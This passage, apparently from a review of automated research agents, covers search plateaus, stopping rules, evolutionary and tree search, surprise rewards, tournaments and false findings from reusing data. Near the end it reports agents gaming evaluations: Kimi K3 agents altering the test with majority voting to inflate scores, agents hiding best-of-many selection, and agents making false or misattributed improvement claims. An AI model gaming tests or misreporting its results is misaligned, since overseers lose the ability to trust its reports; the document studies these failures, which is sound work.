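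The history in the context window seems to be part of the cause. When Cai and colleagues periodically cleared an agent's conversation but kept its files, its average score over 11 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.55. Ordinary compaction had not been enough to get the agents unstuck. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a similar problem it calls "context-stickiness", in which models relied too heavily on the earlier results in their context. Telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration, but the problem disappeared when the researchers removed those results.

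Some of the bias also appears in tasks far simpler than research. In *bandit* problems, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and must balance trying new ones against using the best so far. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that models favoured the best of the few options they had tried, and largely stopped trying new ones after about ten steps. Those models were small and are now old, so the effect may differ in size in current agents.

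Together, these experiments make it unlikely that the keep-or-revert rule is generally the main cause. But the scaffold determines what history the model reads, so Safdar and Saadeldin's advice to improve the workflow may be right even if they overstate the rule's role.

The wording of the instructions may matter too. On ImageNet, the researchers gave the agent five specific directions, and it tried versions of all five. Concrete suggestions may work better than a general request to explore, though the two kinds of instruction were used on very different tasks.

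An agent can also narrow its search by giving up on the alternatives. *Agon* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, reports that agents drop a direction after one negative result, even though a bug in the code is often a more likely explanation for the result. After seeing agents commit too quickly in trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues barred them from writing a paper during the first 48 hours. But a subagent could lift the ban if it judged that the agents had explored enough, and the detector agent still gave up on its approaches too soon.

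### Plateaus in AlphaLab

In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found plateaus on three other problems: writing fast programs for graphics processors, training a small language model in 20 minutes, and forecasting road traffic. In their system, built at Morgan Stanley, one agent proposes experiments and others carry them out. All of them read a shared file of lessons called the playbook. Results improved quickly over the first 10 to 15 experiments, and by experiment 25 to 30 of 50, the best result was typically within 5% of its final value.

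Better results than these plateaus were possible. The table gives the best results for the small language model in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Search | Best result |
|---|---|
| Single call to GPT-5.2 | 1.248 |
| Greedy loop with GPT-5.2 | 1.020 |
| AlphaLab with GPT-5.2, five runs | 0.964 to 1.020 |
| AlphaLab with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.869 |
| AlphaLab with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.758 |

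All five GPT-5.2 runs fell far short of Opus's result with the same number of experiments. The best network in the main GPT-5.2 run read text one byte at a time and had 34 million parameters, although the rules allowed almost 100 million. Opus used 98 million parameters and grouped the bytes into longer tokens. Several runs of one model can evidently reach similar results and still all miss a much better design.

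On the traffic problem, Opus chose a forecasting method called TFT after about ten experiments, when TFT's error was roughly 0.0226 and the runner-up's was 0.0227. It spent nearly all the remaining experiments on TFT. Fourteen of them tried to correct the forecasts afterwards, and none meaningfully improved on the best single model. Opus never tried iTransformer, the method GPT-5.2 preferred. One such correction was very useful when GPT-5.2 applied it to iTransformer. Whether an idea helps can depend on the design it is used with, as with the learning rate and normalisation.

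It is unclear whether this early choice hurt the result. In the main results, TFT has a lower error than iTransformer (0.0214 compared with 0.0220). But an appendix gives 0.0184 for iTransformer with the correction, and the paper does not reconcile the figures. If the main results are right, Opus settled early on the better method. Two of the GPT-5.2 runs on the language-model problem had the opposite fault, moving between designs without developing any far enough.

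The playbook is an obvious possible cause of early settling, since it described TFT to every agent as "the clear winner". But on the language-model problem, a run without the playbook scored 0.994, the same as the average of the five runs with it, so that experiment gives no sign that the playbook helped or hurt.

The greedy loop fared worst on traffic. After 50 experiments its error was 0.0278, while a single call to the same model had produced a forecasting program with an error of 0.0269. Hogan and colleagues blame path dependence, meaning that the loop's early choices limited what it could reach later. Each was run only once, so the single call's lower error may have been luck.

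### Deciding when to stop

AlphaLab's developers set it to stop after 20 experiments in a row without improvement, but this never happened within the budget of 50. Whether such a rule is sensible depends on how often experiments succeed. If each has an independent chance s of improving the result, then:

```
P(20 failures in a row)  =  (1 − s)^20

s = 21%  (Safdar and Saadeldin's saturation regime):   0.9%
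s = 2.9% (Karpathy's agent, 20 successes in 700):       56%
```

At a success rate of 21%, 20 straight failures would be a strong sign that something had changed. At the rate of Karpathy's agent, they would be routine, and the rule would have had a better than even chance of ending the run before its first improvement. (In practice, early experiments tend to succeed more often than later ones.)

In *SelfAI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model decides after each round whether the agent should stop. The agent stops only if the model judges that the agent has tested all the promising options, that the untested ones are unlikely to do better, and that the best result has improved significantly since the start. The third condition prevents the agent from stopping before it has made significant progress, but it would also keep the agent searching if the starting point happened to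 be the best option.

They score each search on its result and its timing:

```
score  =  gain × (1 − (t_best + t_stop) / 2)

gain      how close the best result is to the best possible (0 to 1)
t_best    share of the trials used when the agent found the best option (1 if it never did)
t_stop    share of the trials used when the agent stopped
```

In a test on house prices, one version of SelfAI found the best settings after 1.9% of the trials, stopped immediately, and scored 0.98. An exhaustive search of every setting found them sooner, after 0.6%, but continued to the end and scored 0.50.

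The formula can also reward stopping too early. Another version stopped after 4% of the trials without finding the best settings, yet it scored 0.469, slightly more than the 0.465 for a conventional search that found them using nearly the whole budget. This was harmless here because the two results were 0.840 and 0.841, but on a harder problem the best option may be far better than the second best.

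Across all the tasks, a language model with no stopping rule used every trial and found the best option 93% of the time. The SelfAI version with the highest score used only 40% of the trials and found the best option 86% of the time, a difference of one task. With other models, however, the success rate fell as low as 50%, and Wu and colleagues describe cases where an agent stopped soon after an early improvement and left promising options untested.

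Most of these tasks were small grids of settings whose results the researchers already had, and the model could read a list of everything it had not tried. Open-ended research has no such list. An agent that can't think of any other promising options may conclude that it has tested them all, even though it may just be stuck.

### An exhausted problem or a stuck agent

A long run of failures looks the same whether no better solution exists or the agent is looking in the wrong place. The first thing to check is what the failed attempts have in common. Five failed variations on one attention component suggest that changing it further will bring little improvement, but they are poor evidence about the rest of the network. Failures across many different kinds of attempts would be better evidence about the problem as a whole.

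Another check is to start again without the old conversation. If a new run reaches a better score, as in the tests by Cai and colleagues, the first agent was stuck. If several new runs take different approaches and end at the same score, there may be little improvement left to find. This test works best when at least one run uses a different model, because the five GPT-5.2 runs in AlphaLab would have been misleading on their own.

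An agent may also stop improving because it has tried all the changes it is allowed to make. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose again once the agent could read papers and change the network's code, so the earlier plateau was not the highest accuracy possible. But if its instructions had mostly confined it to adjusting settings until then, it may have searched those settings thoroughly. In that case, the remedy is to allow the agent more kinds of changes, since a more adventurous agent with the same permissions would also have failed to improve.

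*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) applies a similar idea to literature searches. A supervising model tracks how many new documents each search finds and how similar the agent's queries are. If the searches find few new documents and the queries become repetitive, the supervisor intervenes and gives the agent several cycles to recover. It ends the search only if the number of new documents stays close to zero after several interventions, and it favors intervening again over stopping if parts of the question are still not covered.

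Forcing an agent to continue may confirm that it was right to stop. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to accept the first explanation that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. An outside program kept one agent from finishing until it had tested combinations it had skipped. The agent found nothing better and kept the original version, with better evidence that it was a reasonable choice. Nobody made a comparable check at the end of the ImageNet work, so that plateau could have occurred because the agent settled too early or because there was nothing better to find.

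## Methods for keeping several hypotheses in play

In the image-classifier example, a greedy loop discards the version with normalisation because it scores 79% instead of 80%. A search that kept this version alongside the best one could still add the higher learning rate later. Researchers have built several kinds of search that keep such alternatives. All of them use some experiments on the alternatives, which leaves fewer for the best idea.

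### Populations and islands

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) presented FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores the model's output. FunSearch beat the best known results on several important problems. AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model "mutates" some of the better programs, and an evaluator supplied by the user scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

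A single population can still fill up with descendants of one early success. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, divide the population into islands, run the loop separately on each one, and periodically let top-scoring programs migrate between them (*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, 2026). The DeepEvolve system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands. To choose a program to modify, it takes the best one on the current island with probability 0.7 and explores with probability 0.3.

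Even with islands, a program that scores slightly below its neighbours can be discarded. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for document search, therefore gives each island a grid, using a method called MAP-Elites. The axes are code length and how much the code differs from the rest of the population. A new program enters if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there. In the classifier example, the 79% version would survive if it fell into a different cell from the 80% version.

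Islands divide the evaluation budget, so with 100 evaluations and five islands, each island gets 20, and several may make the same discovery. The amount of exchange between islands is therefore important. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied the probability of combining programs from different islands between 0 and 0.5 on one problem. Results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tested.

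Two experiments suggest that keeping varied programs can improve the final score. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), a grid that kept varied programs did better than an archive that admitted any program better than its worst member, and only the versions with a grid surpassed AlphaEvolve's results. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) had a language model rewrite problem descriptions to make a solver finish sooner. Showing the model earlier attempts that behaved differently led to a speedup 1.30 times as large as showing it the five fastest. But that advantage came largely from one type of problem, and results varied more between problems than between strategies.

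### Rejecting near-duplicates

A population-based search wastes evaluations if the language model keeps proposing almost the same program. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) therefore checks each proposal before running it. It converts the code into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If the highest cosine similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. The check adds relatively little time when each evaluation is slow.

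ShinkaEvolve also controls how strongly the search favours its best programs. One of its methods ranks them by score and chooses each as a parent with a probability that depends on its rank r:

```
probability of choosing a program  ∝  r^(−α)

α = 0:            every program is equally likely
α = 1:            with three programs, 55%, 27% and 18%
α very large:     always the best program, as in greedy search
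```

ShinkaEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's result on the 26-circle packing problem within 150 evaluations, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. This result came from the whole system, so it does not show how much rejecting near-duplicates contributed. The system by Xin and colleagues later set a record on the same problem.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested five rules for rejecting similar candidates. They built 12 simple search programs and ran them on five tasks, with no rule and with each rule separately. They defined the diversity of a set of candidates as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Higher scores are better in every row of the table, and each score is an average over the 12 programs.

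| Task | Diversity, no rule | Diversity, average with rules | Score, no rule | Score, best of the five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a job before a deadline | 0.02 | 0.06 | −91.94 | −91.68 |
| Moving data between clouds | 0.127 | 0.142 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Shortest route through 100 cities | 0.095 | 0.100 | −1,719 | −1,721 |
| Packing 26 circles | 0.26 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 2.34 |
| Writing a prompt for maths problems | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

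Diversity rose on four tasks, usually only slightly, but scores barely changed. The best rule for each task beat having no rule on only one task, and by far less than the uncertainty. ShinkaEvolve's combination of a 0.95 threshold and a judge matched the plain programs on two tasks and scored slightly lower on three. Showing that a rule raises diversity therefore does not show that it improves the findings. The measure also has an obvious weakness, because two programs can implement the same idea in very different-looking code.

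These results don't contradict those from *CodeEvolve*, which used different tasks and a different way of preserving variety. Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that variety may help a search that started badly and distract one that started well. But it's hard to know which kind of search you have while it is still running.

### The upper-confidence rule

A tree of hypotheses keeps its old branches, but something has to decide which one to extend. In Arbor, a language model makes this choice. Many tree searches use a formula instead, the upper-confidence rule, and extend the branch with the highest value of:

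```
value  =  mean + c · sqrt(ln N / n)

mean   average result from this branch so far
n      number of visits to this branch
N      number of visits to all the competing branches together
c      how much weight to give to exploration
```

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a branch receives more visits and grows slowly while the search is busy elsewhere. Suppose the search has made N = 100 visits and c = 0.2:

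| Branch | Mean | Visits | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

The other 15 visits went to branches with lower values. The search chooses B despite A's higher average because five visits are too few to rule out that B is the better branch. If B's mean stays at 0.60, its value falls below A's after four more visits, each one an experiment, and the search returns to A. With c = 0, the search would be greedy and stay with A as long as A had the higher average.

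The calculation takes almost no computing time, but c has to suit the scale of the scores. A value of 0.2 makes sense for scores between 0 and 1 but would have almost no effect if scores differed by hundreds. The rule also uses a branch's past results to predict its future ones, which is less reasonable when a single new idea could transform the branch.

### Surprise as a reward

The upper-confidence rule needs a numerical score for every result, which a loop that seeks explanations may not have. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise as the score. Its system receives a dataset without a research question and looks for hypotheses whose test results change a language model's estimate of how likely they are to be true.

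To measure the change, AutoDiscovery asks the model m times whether a hypothesis is true, then shows it the test results and asks m times again. If k_before and k_after are the numbers of "true" answers, the average beliefs are:

```
belief before  =  (1 + k_before) / (2 + m)
belief after   =  (1 + k_before + k_after) / (2 + 2m)
reward         =  1 if the belief crosses 0.5, otherwise 0
```

Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterwards. Its belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, which counts as a surprise. If it answered "true" three times afterwards instead, the belief would be 0.55 and the reward zero, because the formula pools the new answers with the old ones.

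AutoDiscovery searches a tree in which each node is a hypothesis. It picks a node using a version of the upper-confidence rule, in which the mean reward is the share of surprises in that part of the tree. The language model then reads the earlier experiments on the branch and proposes a new hypothesis. Other agents write and run the analysis, and the system adds the reward to the totals of every node above. A node can gain more children only as its visits increase, so the search doesn't expand one area too quickly.

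Agarwal and colleagues allowed each method 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than its competitors, which included greedy tree search and independent sampling, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. People with postgraduate training in science or engineering found 67% of its surprises surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that a language model called surprising, interesting or useful, the share that people found surprising was between 11% and 21%.

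In the same study, people rated the hypotheses about equally interesting whichever reward had guided the search (0.73 for AutoDiscovery's surprise reward and 0.73 to 0.76 for the others), and about equally useful (0.79 and 0.78 to 0.80). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Another possible explanation is that surprising findings are no more useful than others.

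A bug that reverses the sign of a correlation could make a result look surprising and earn the full reward. Annotators judged 98% of 175 sampled implementations valid, so such mistakes were rare, but a search for surprising results will tend to collect them. A finding may also count as surprising only because the model has little knowledge of the field.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* identified the best-documented problem, which is that a finding can count as a surprise even if earlier results implied it. When the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before each test, about half of the old surprises disappeared and some new ones appeared, for a net drop of about 37%. Experts judged that earlier findings had already substantially implied 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

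Rewarding the search only for the surprises that remained produced almost the same number of them as before. Changing which hypotheses the search tested worked better. It discarded candidates if earlier findings already shifted the model's belief by more than 0.2, removed duplicates, and preferred candidates unlike those already tested. Together these changes produced about 41 more remaining surprises per run, a gain of 31%, and roughly half of that gain came from removing duplicates. The hypotheses also became more diverse. But the filter and the final count both relied on the same model's beliefs and the same way of retrieving earlier findings, so part of the gain may reflect this overlap. Nobody checked whether the extra surprises were more useful to scientists.

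### Tournaments

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025; latest version in *Nature*, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0. One agent generates hypotheses from the literature and from simulated debates, and another reviews them. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs, using debates of several turns over which is better for the leading hypotheses and a single comparison for the rest.

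The results feed an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200, gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses. The standard formula for the expected result is:

```
expected score of A against B  =  1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

A hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time, and an upset moves the ratings more than an expected win does. Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation, so the tournament prioritises new and highly rated hypotheses and tends to match similar ones. An evolution agent combines or refines the top-rated hypotheses into new versions, which then have to compete. It never overwrites the originals, so a bad revision does not destroy a good idea. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

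Across 203 research goals, the ranking agent's best ratings rose throughout the run. Because the system was grading its own work, this doesn't show that the later hypotheses were more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues ran several checks using outside evidence.

Experts compared Co-Scientist with three other models on 11 goals, without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist came first by a narrow margin, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, where random ranking would give 2.5. The experts rated its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

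The researchers also tested individual agents on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. The evolution agent raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%. Giving the reviewer a search engine barely improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but helped much more with judging novelty. For ideas that had already been published, the reviewer gave an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

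Three of five existing drugs that Co-Scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited the cancer cells in the laboratory. One of three suggestions with no earlier preclinical evidence, a compound called KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against a non-cancerous control, but two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched a discovery that its collaborators had not yet published.

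The match with the unpublished discovery is the most direct support for the ranking, but it is a single case. In the drug tests, experts picked the candidates from the top of the list, and nobody tested low-ranked hypotheses for comparison. The experiments show that Co-Scientist can suggest active drugs, but not that hypotheses with higher Elo ratings are more likely to succeed in the laboratory.

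### Independent starts

A simpler way to consider several ideas is to generate many independent attempts before refining any. Sakarvadia and colleagues turned to this after their diversity rules had failed to help. They noticed that the median score of a search's first 15 candidates often predicted the best score it would eventually reach. This could just mean that good search programs do well from the beginning, so they tested the idea by changing the start:

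1. Ask the language model for many independent improvements to the same initial solution, without showing it any earlier attempts.
2. Stop when the quality of these attempts levels off. This is the convergence criterion.
3. Choose the 15 best, leaving out near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.98.
4. Use them as the starting population for an ordinary sequential search with the rest of the budget.

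Suppose the attempts come in batches of ten, and the best score so far after each batch is 60, 68, 71, 71 and 71. More independent attempts would probably add little, so the remaining budget should go to refinement.

Making independent attempts first and then refining did better on all five tasks than refining from the start or making only independent attempts, with the same total number of tokens. Stricter filtering made the initial population more diverse but lowered its average quality, and the final results were worse. Starting ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and another established system from the single best early solution raised their final scores by 2% to 21%, even after counting the tokens used for the early attempts.

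The researchers identified the levelling-off point in completed parallel runs. They recommend checking after each batch in practice, but a live search could mistake a temporary plateau for convergence. The benefit may also depend on the problem. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, the strategy that showed the model varied attempts did 1.37 times as well when it skipped the initial round of context-free attempts.

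### Control from outside the agents

An agent that controls its own search can abandon alternatives at any time. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) give this control to a separate program, the controller. In their system, Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, the controller assigns research cycles to several workers, each with its own files and its own best version so far. Workers read one another's conclusions at the start of a cycle and publish new ones at the end. The controller can also clear the accumulated history at intervals and keep only the best program, much as Cai and colleagues did to get agents unstuck.

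Within each cycle, one agent writes a contract containing a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, which is a list of conditions that the work must meet. A second agent carries out the contract. The controller marks the contract complete if an attempt meets every condition, but replaces the worker's best program only if the new one is correct and scores strictly higher. A contract that tests a bad idea can therefore be completed without changing the best program. Each worker's search is still greedy, so the variety comes from running several workers.

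In one run, the system used Claude Opus 5 to improve a network that turns pieces of a long document into small adjustments to a language model, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the document. The system tried several kinds of change. Redesigning the network and adding training objectives never took accuracy above 51.7%. Making the combination of adjustments depend on the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes brought it to 98.0%. The test used artificial documents with hidden numbers, so the method may not work as well on real ones.

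Lange and colleagues ran their ablations on a different task, which was to improve the program that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems. They ran each configuration three times.

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| One, two or four workers | Two workers matched the best score of one in less than half the time; four brought no further gain |
| Two workers with or without shared knowledge | Sharing sped up progress and narrowed the gap between workers, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant |
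| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, each in its own coding tool | Kimi K3 reached similar scores to Claude faster and at a quarter of the cost; GPT-5.6 Sol never tuned the settings after changing the algorithm |

Adding workers did not reliably produce more ideas, and Lange and colleagues suspect that larger groups concentrate on similar local improvements. The best two-worker program used such aggressive settings that training sometimes failed in repeat runs. All these versions kept the contracts and rubrics, so the ablations do not show how much either contributes.

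The rubrics also did not cover a serious problem. In two of the three Kimi K3 runs, the agent changed how the trained model was tested, for instance by letting it take a majority vote over several answers instead of giving one. This raised the score without improving the training. The agent had been told to improve the training, but not to keep the test the same. The researchers found the change only by inspecting the programs by hand, and they excluded the affected results. A test that the agent could not edit, like the one in *TDAD*, would probably have prevented the problem.

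## False findings from testing the same data again and again

The agents that switched to a majority vote raised their scores by changing the test. An agent can also get a misleading result from an unaltered test if it reuses the same data often enough.

### How many false positives to expect

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. Researchers often accept a finding if its p-value is at most α = 0.05, so a test of a true null hypothesis gives a false positive 5% of the time. For m independent tests of true null hypotheses, false positives accumulate in the same way as errors over many cycles:

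```
P(at least one false positive)      =  1 − (1 − α)^m
expected number of false positives  =  α × m

α = 0.05, m = 166:   1 − 0.95^166  =  99.98%    0.05 × 166  =  8.3
```

An average Kosmos run includes 166 data-analysis rollouts. If each tested one relationship that did not exist, about eight of those relationships would look significant. The true number could be lower, because some relationships are real and some rollouts test nothing, or higher, because other rollouts run many tests.

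In a loop, the agent follows up these false positives disproportionately often because it chooses its next tasks from the results that looked promising. Further analyses of the same data are a poor way to catch them, because if two substances rise together by chance in 17 mice, related substances in the same mice will often show the pattern too.

### When the data suggest the hypothesis

The formula assumes that someone chose the tests in advance. Suppose instead that an agent has data from a randomised trial with 18 outcomes, and the treatment does nothing. The agent prints the averages for both groups, notices that the largest difference is in earnings, and tests only that. Its log contains one test, but it has in effect compared all 18 outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and equally variable, it would find p < 0.05 about 60% of the time.

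In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

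The agents could also choose subgroups and control variables, which helps explain why Luna was so far above 60%. Its statistical code was sound. In a related experiment, the researchers ran programs that Luna had written on new datasets with no effect, and only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The false findings came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it. The word "compelling" in the prompt encouraged this, although the agents were also told to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

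### Why ordinary corrections fall short

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 166 tests, the threshold would be 0.05 / 166, or about 0.0003. This works if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes everything the agent might report. An agent that chooses each test after seeing the previous result has no such list. If earnings had shown no effect, the agent might have tested health, and then health among older participants. It never ran those tests, but being able to run them raised its chance of a false finding.

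When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sol the data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, it counted 26 analyses and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But its count varied with the data, ranging from 6 to 194 on random subsamples. Across all these runs, Sol settled on 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for 129 tests would raise the p-value to its maximum of 1. The correction for 26 was therefore too small to be valid, though it was already enough to make the finding statistically insignificant. In the simulated trials, no agent gave a corrected p-value as its main result.

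Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the selection directly. They rerun the agent many times on random subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis again:

```
corrected p  =  p·a1 / (p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0)

a1   how often the agent chooses the analysis again when its p-value is
     at least as low as the original
a0   how often it does so when the p-value is higher

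Luna, fast-food data:  p = 0.0252,  a1 = 12.6%,  a0 = 7.2%
corrected p  =  0.00318 / (0.00318 + 0.07019)  =  0.043
```

If the agent ignores significance, a1 equals a0 and the p-value does not change. In the simulated trials, a test based on this correction reduced Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%. However, it took 640 reruns per finding and detected a real effect of moderate size 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

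The method needs fixed instructions and an agent that often chooses the same analysis when rerun. In 19 of 99 trials, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any rerun. A research loop does not meet these conditions well because each rerun would have to repeat all the cycles that led to the finding.

### Selection without p-values

Loops that try to improve a score have the same problem, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation excluded selection that went beyond what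 the task's rules allowed.

Testing on new data usually shows which gains were due to luck. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), three modified versions of a small coding agent came first in their screening tests. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 percentage points, and the study could not confirm any of them. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents tuned a program on one year's data, and the gains shrank by two-thirds on data from a later year.

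False claims of improvement seem to be common. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the logged results of 119 runs on tasks such as chip design and language-model training. Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. These figures cover false claims of every kind, so selection may account for only some of them.

Agents appear to invent numbers less often than they misreport real ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from the *Into the Unknown* submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Some of these may be mix-ups rather than attempts to present a better result.

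Agents don't always choose analyses because the results look significant. On the fast-food data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was no more likely to choose its analysis when the result looked significant. It explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". But the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), biased instructions affected how agents described their results but not the estimates. How much an agent selects evidently depends on the model, the task and the request, so it's risky to assume that an agent that is careful in one setting will be careful in another.

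### POPPER and e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, which lets an agent choose each test after seeing earlier results while still limiting false positives. POPPER starts with a broad hypothesis, for example that the gene *ZAP70* regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. One agent designs a test of something that should hold if the gene has no such role. Another agent runs the test and returns a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value.

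An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expectation is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from betting 1 unit against the null hypothesis. If the bettor stakes the whole payout on the next bet each time, the bettor's wealth is the product of the e-values. If the null hypothesis is true, the expectation of this product is still at most 1, so it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. (If it reached 20 in 6% of cases, those cases alone would bring the average to 1.2.) The agent can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20.

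POPPER's conversion formula is e = κ · p^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this becomes e = 1 / (2√p). Three moderately strong results are then enough:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 3 | 30 |

The product is 30, which exceeds 20, so the agent rejects the null hypothesis. It did not have to decide in advance how many tests to run, but the standard for any single test is stricter, since one test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 alone. Unsuccessful tests also count toward the product. In the *ZAP70* example, the first test found nothing (p = 1) and halved the product, before two later tests brought it to about 31.

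The guarantee depends on three conditions, and an agent can break each of them:

1. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true. POPPER tested whether *ZAP70* and interleukin-2 genes are active in the same tissues. They could be, simply because immune cells use both, even if one did not regulate the other.
2. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen. The agent that designs the tests therefore sees the names of tables and columns but not the data. The agent that runs them does see the data, and could try several analyses and return the lowest p-value.
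3. The decision to stop may depend only on the results so far. An agent would break the guarantee if it left out disappointing tests or reset the product to 1 after a bad start.

The second condition is the hardest for a research loop to meet. If a hypothesis came from a pattern in a dataset, testing it on that dataset breaks the condition before the first bet.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER at the 10% level, where the product has to reach only 10. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of real datasets, which removed the relationships between them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses on three benchmarks and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, accepted 17% to 31% of the false ones.

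The protection failed when the agents broke its conditions. POPPER normally has a language model reject irrelevant tests, and without this step it accepted 30% and 34% of false hypotheses on the two genetics benchmarks. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, it accepted 78% on one of them. These models are old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. But even with a perfect agent, the limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so a loop that tested 100 false hypotheses at the 5% level could still accept up to five on average.

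### Arbor's held-out gate

A simpler protection is to keep some data out of the search. Arbor does this with its held-out gate, a test score that a change must improve before it enters the best program. On Terminal-Bench, the two sets of tasks ranked Arbor and Claude Code differently. The numbers of tasks solved follow from the percentages that Jin and colleagues report:

| Tasks solved | Start | Claude Code | Arbor |
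|---|---|---|---|
| Development (36 tasks) | 58.33% (21) | 75.00% (27) | 72.22% (26) |
| Held-out test (53 tasks) | 69.81% (37) | 71.70% (38) | 77.36% (41) |

Claude Code led by one task in development and trailed by three on the test. Its own progress is more informative. It gained six tasks out of 36 in development but only one out of 53 on the test. Jin and colleagues see this as overfitting, meaning the changes suited the development tasks in particular. That is plausible, but with so few tasks it could also be chance.

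Across all six of Arbor's research problems, 61 of 249 nodes improved on the starting program's development score, and 25 of those passed the gate. The other 36 were not necessarily false findings, because some may have been real improvements on the starting program that were still worse than the best version so far.

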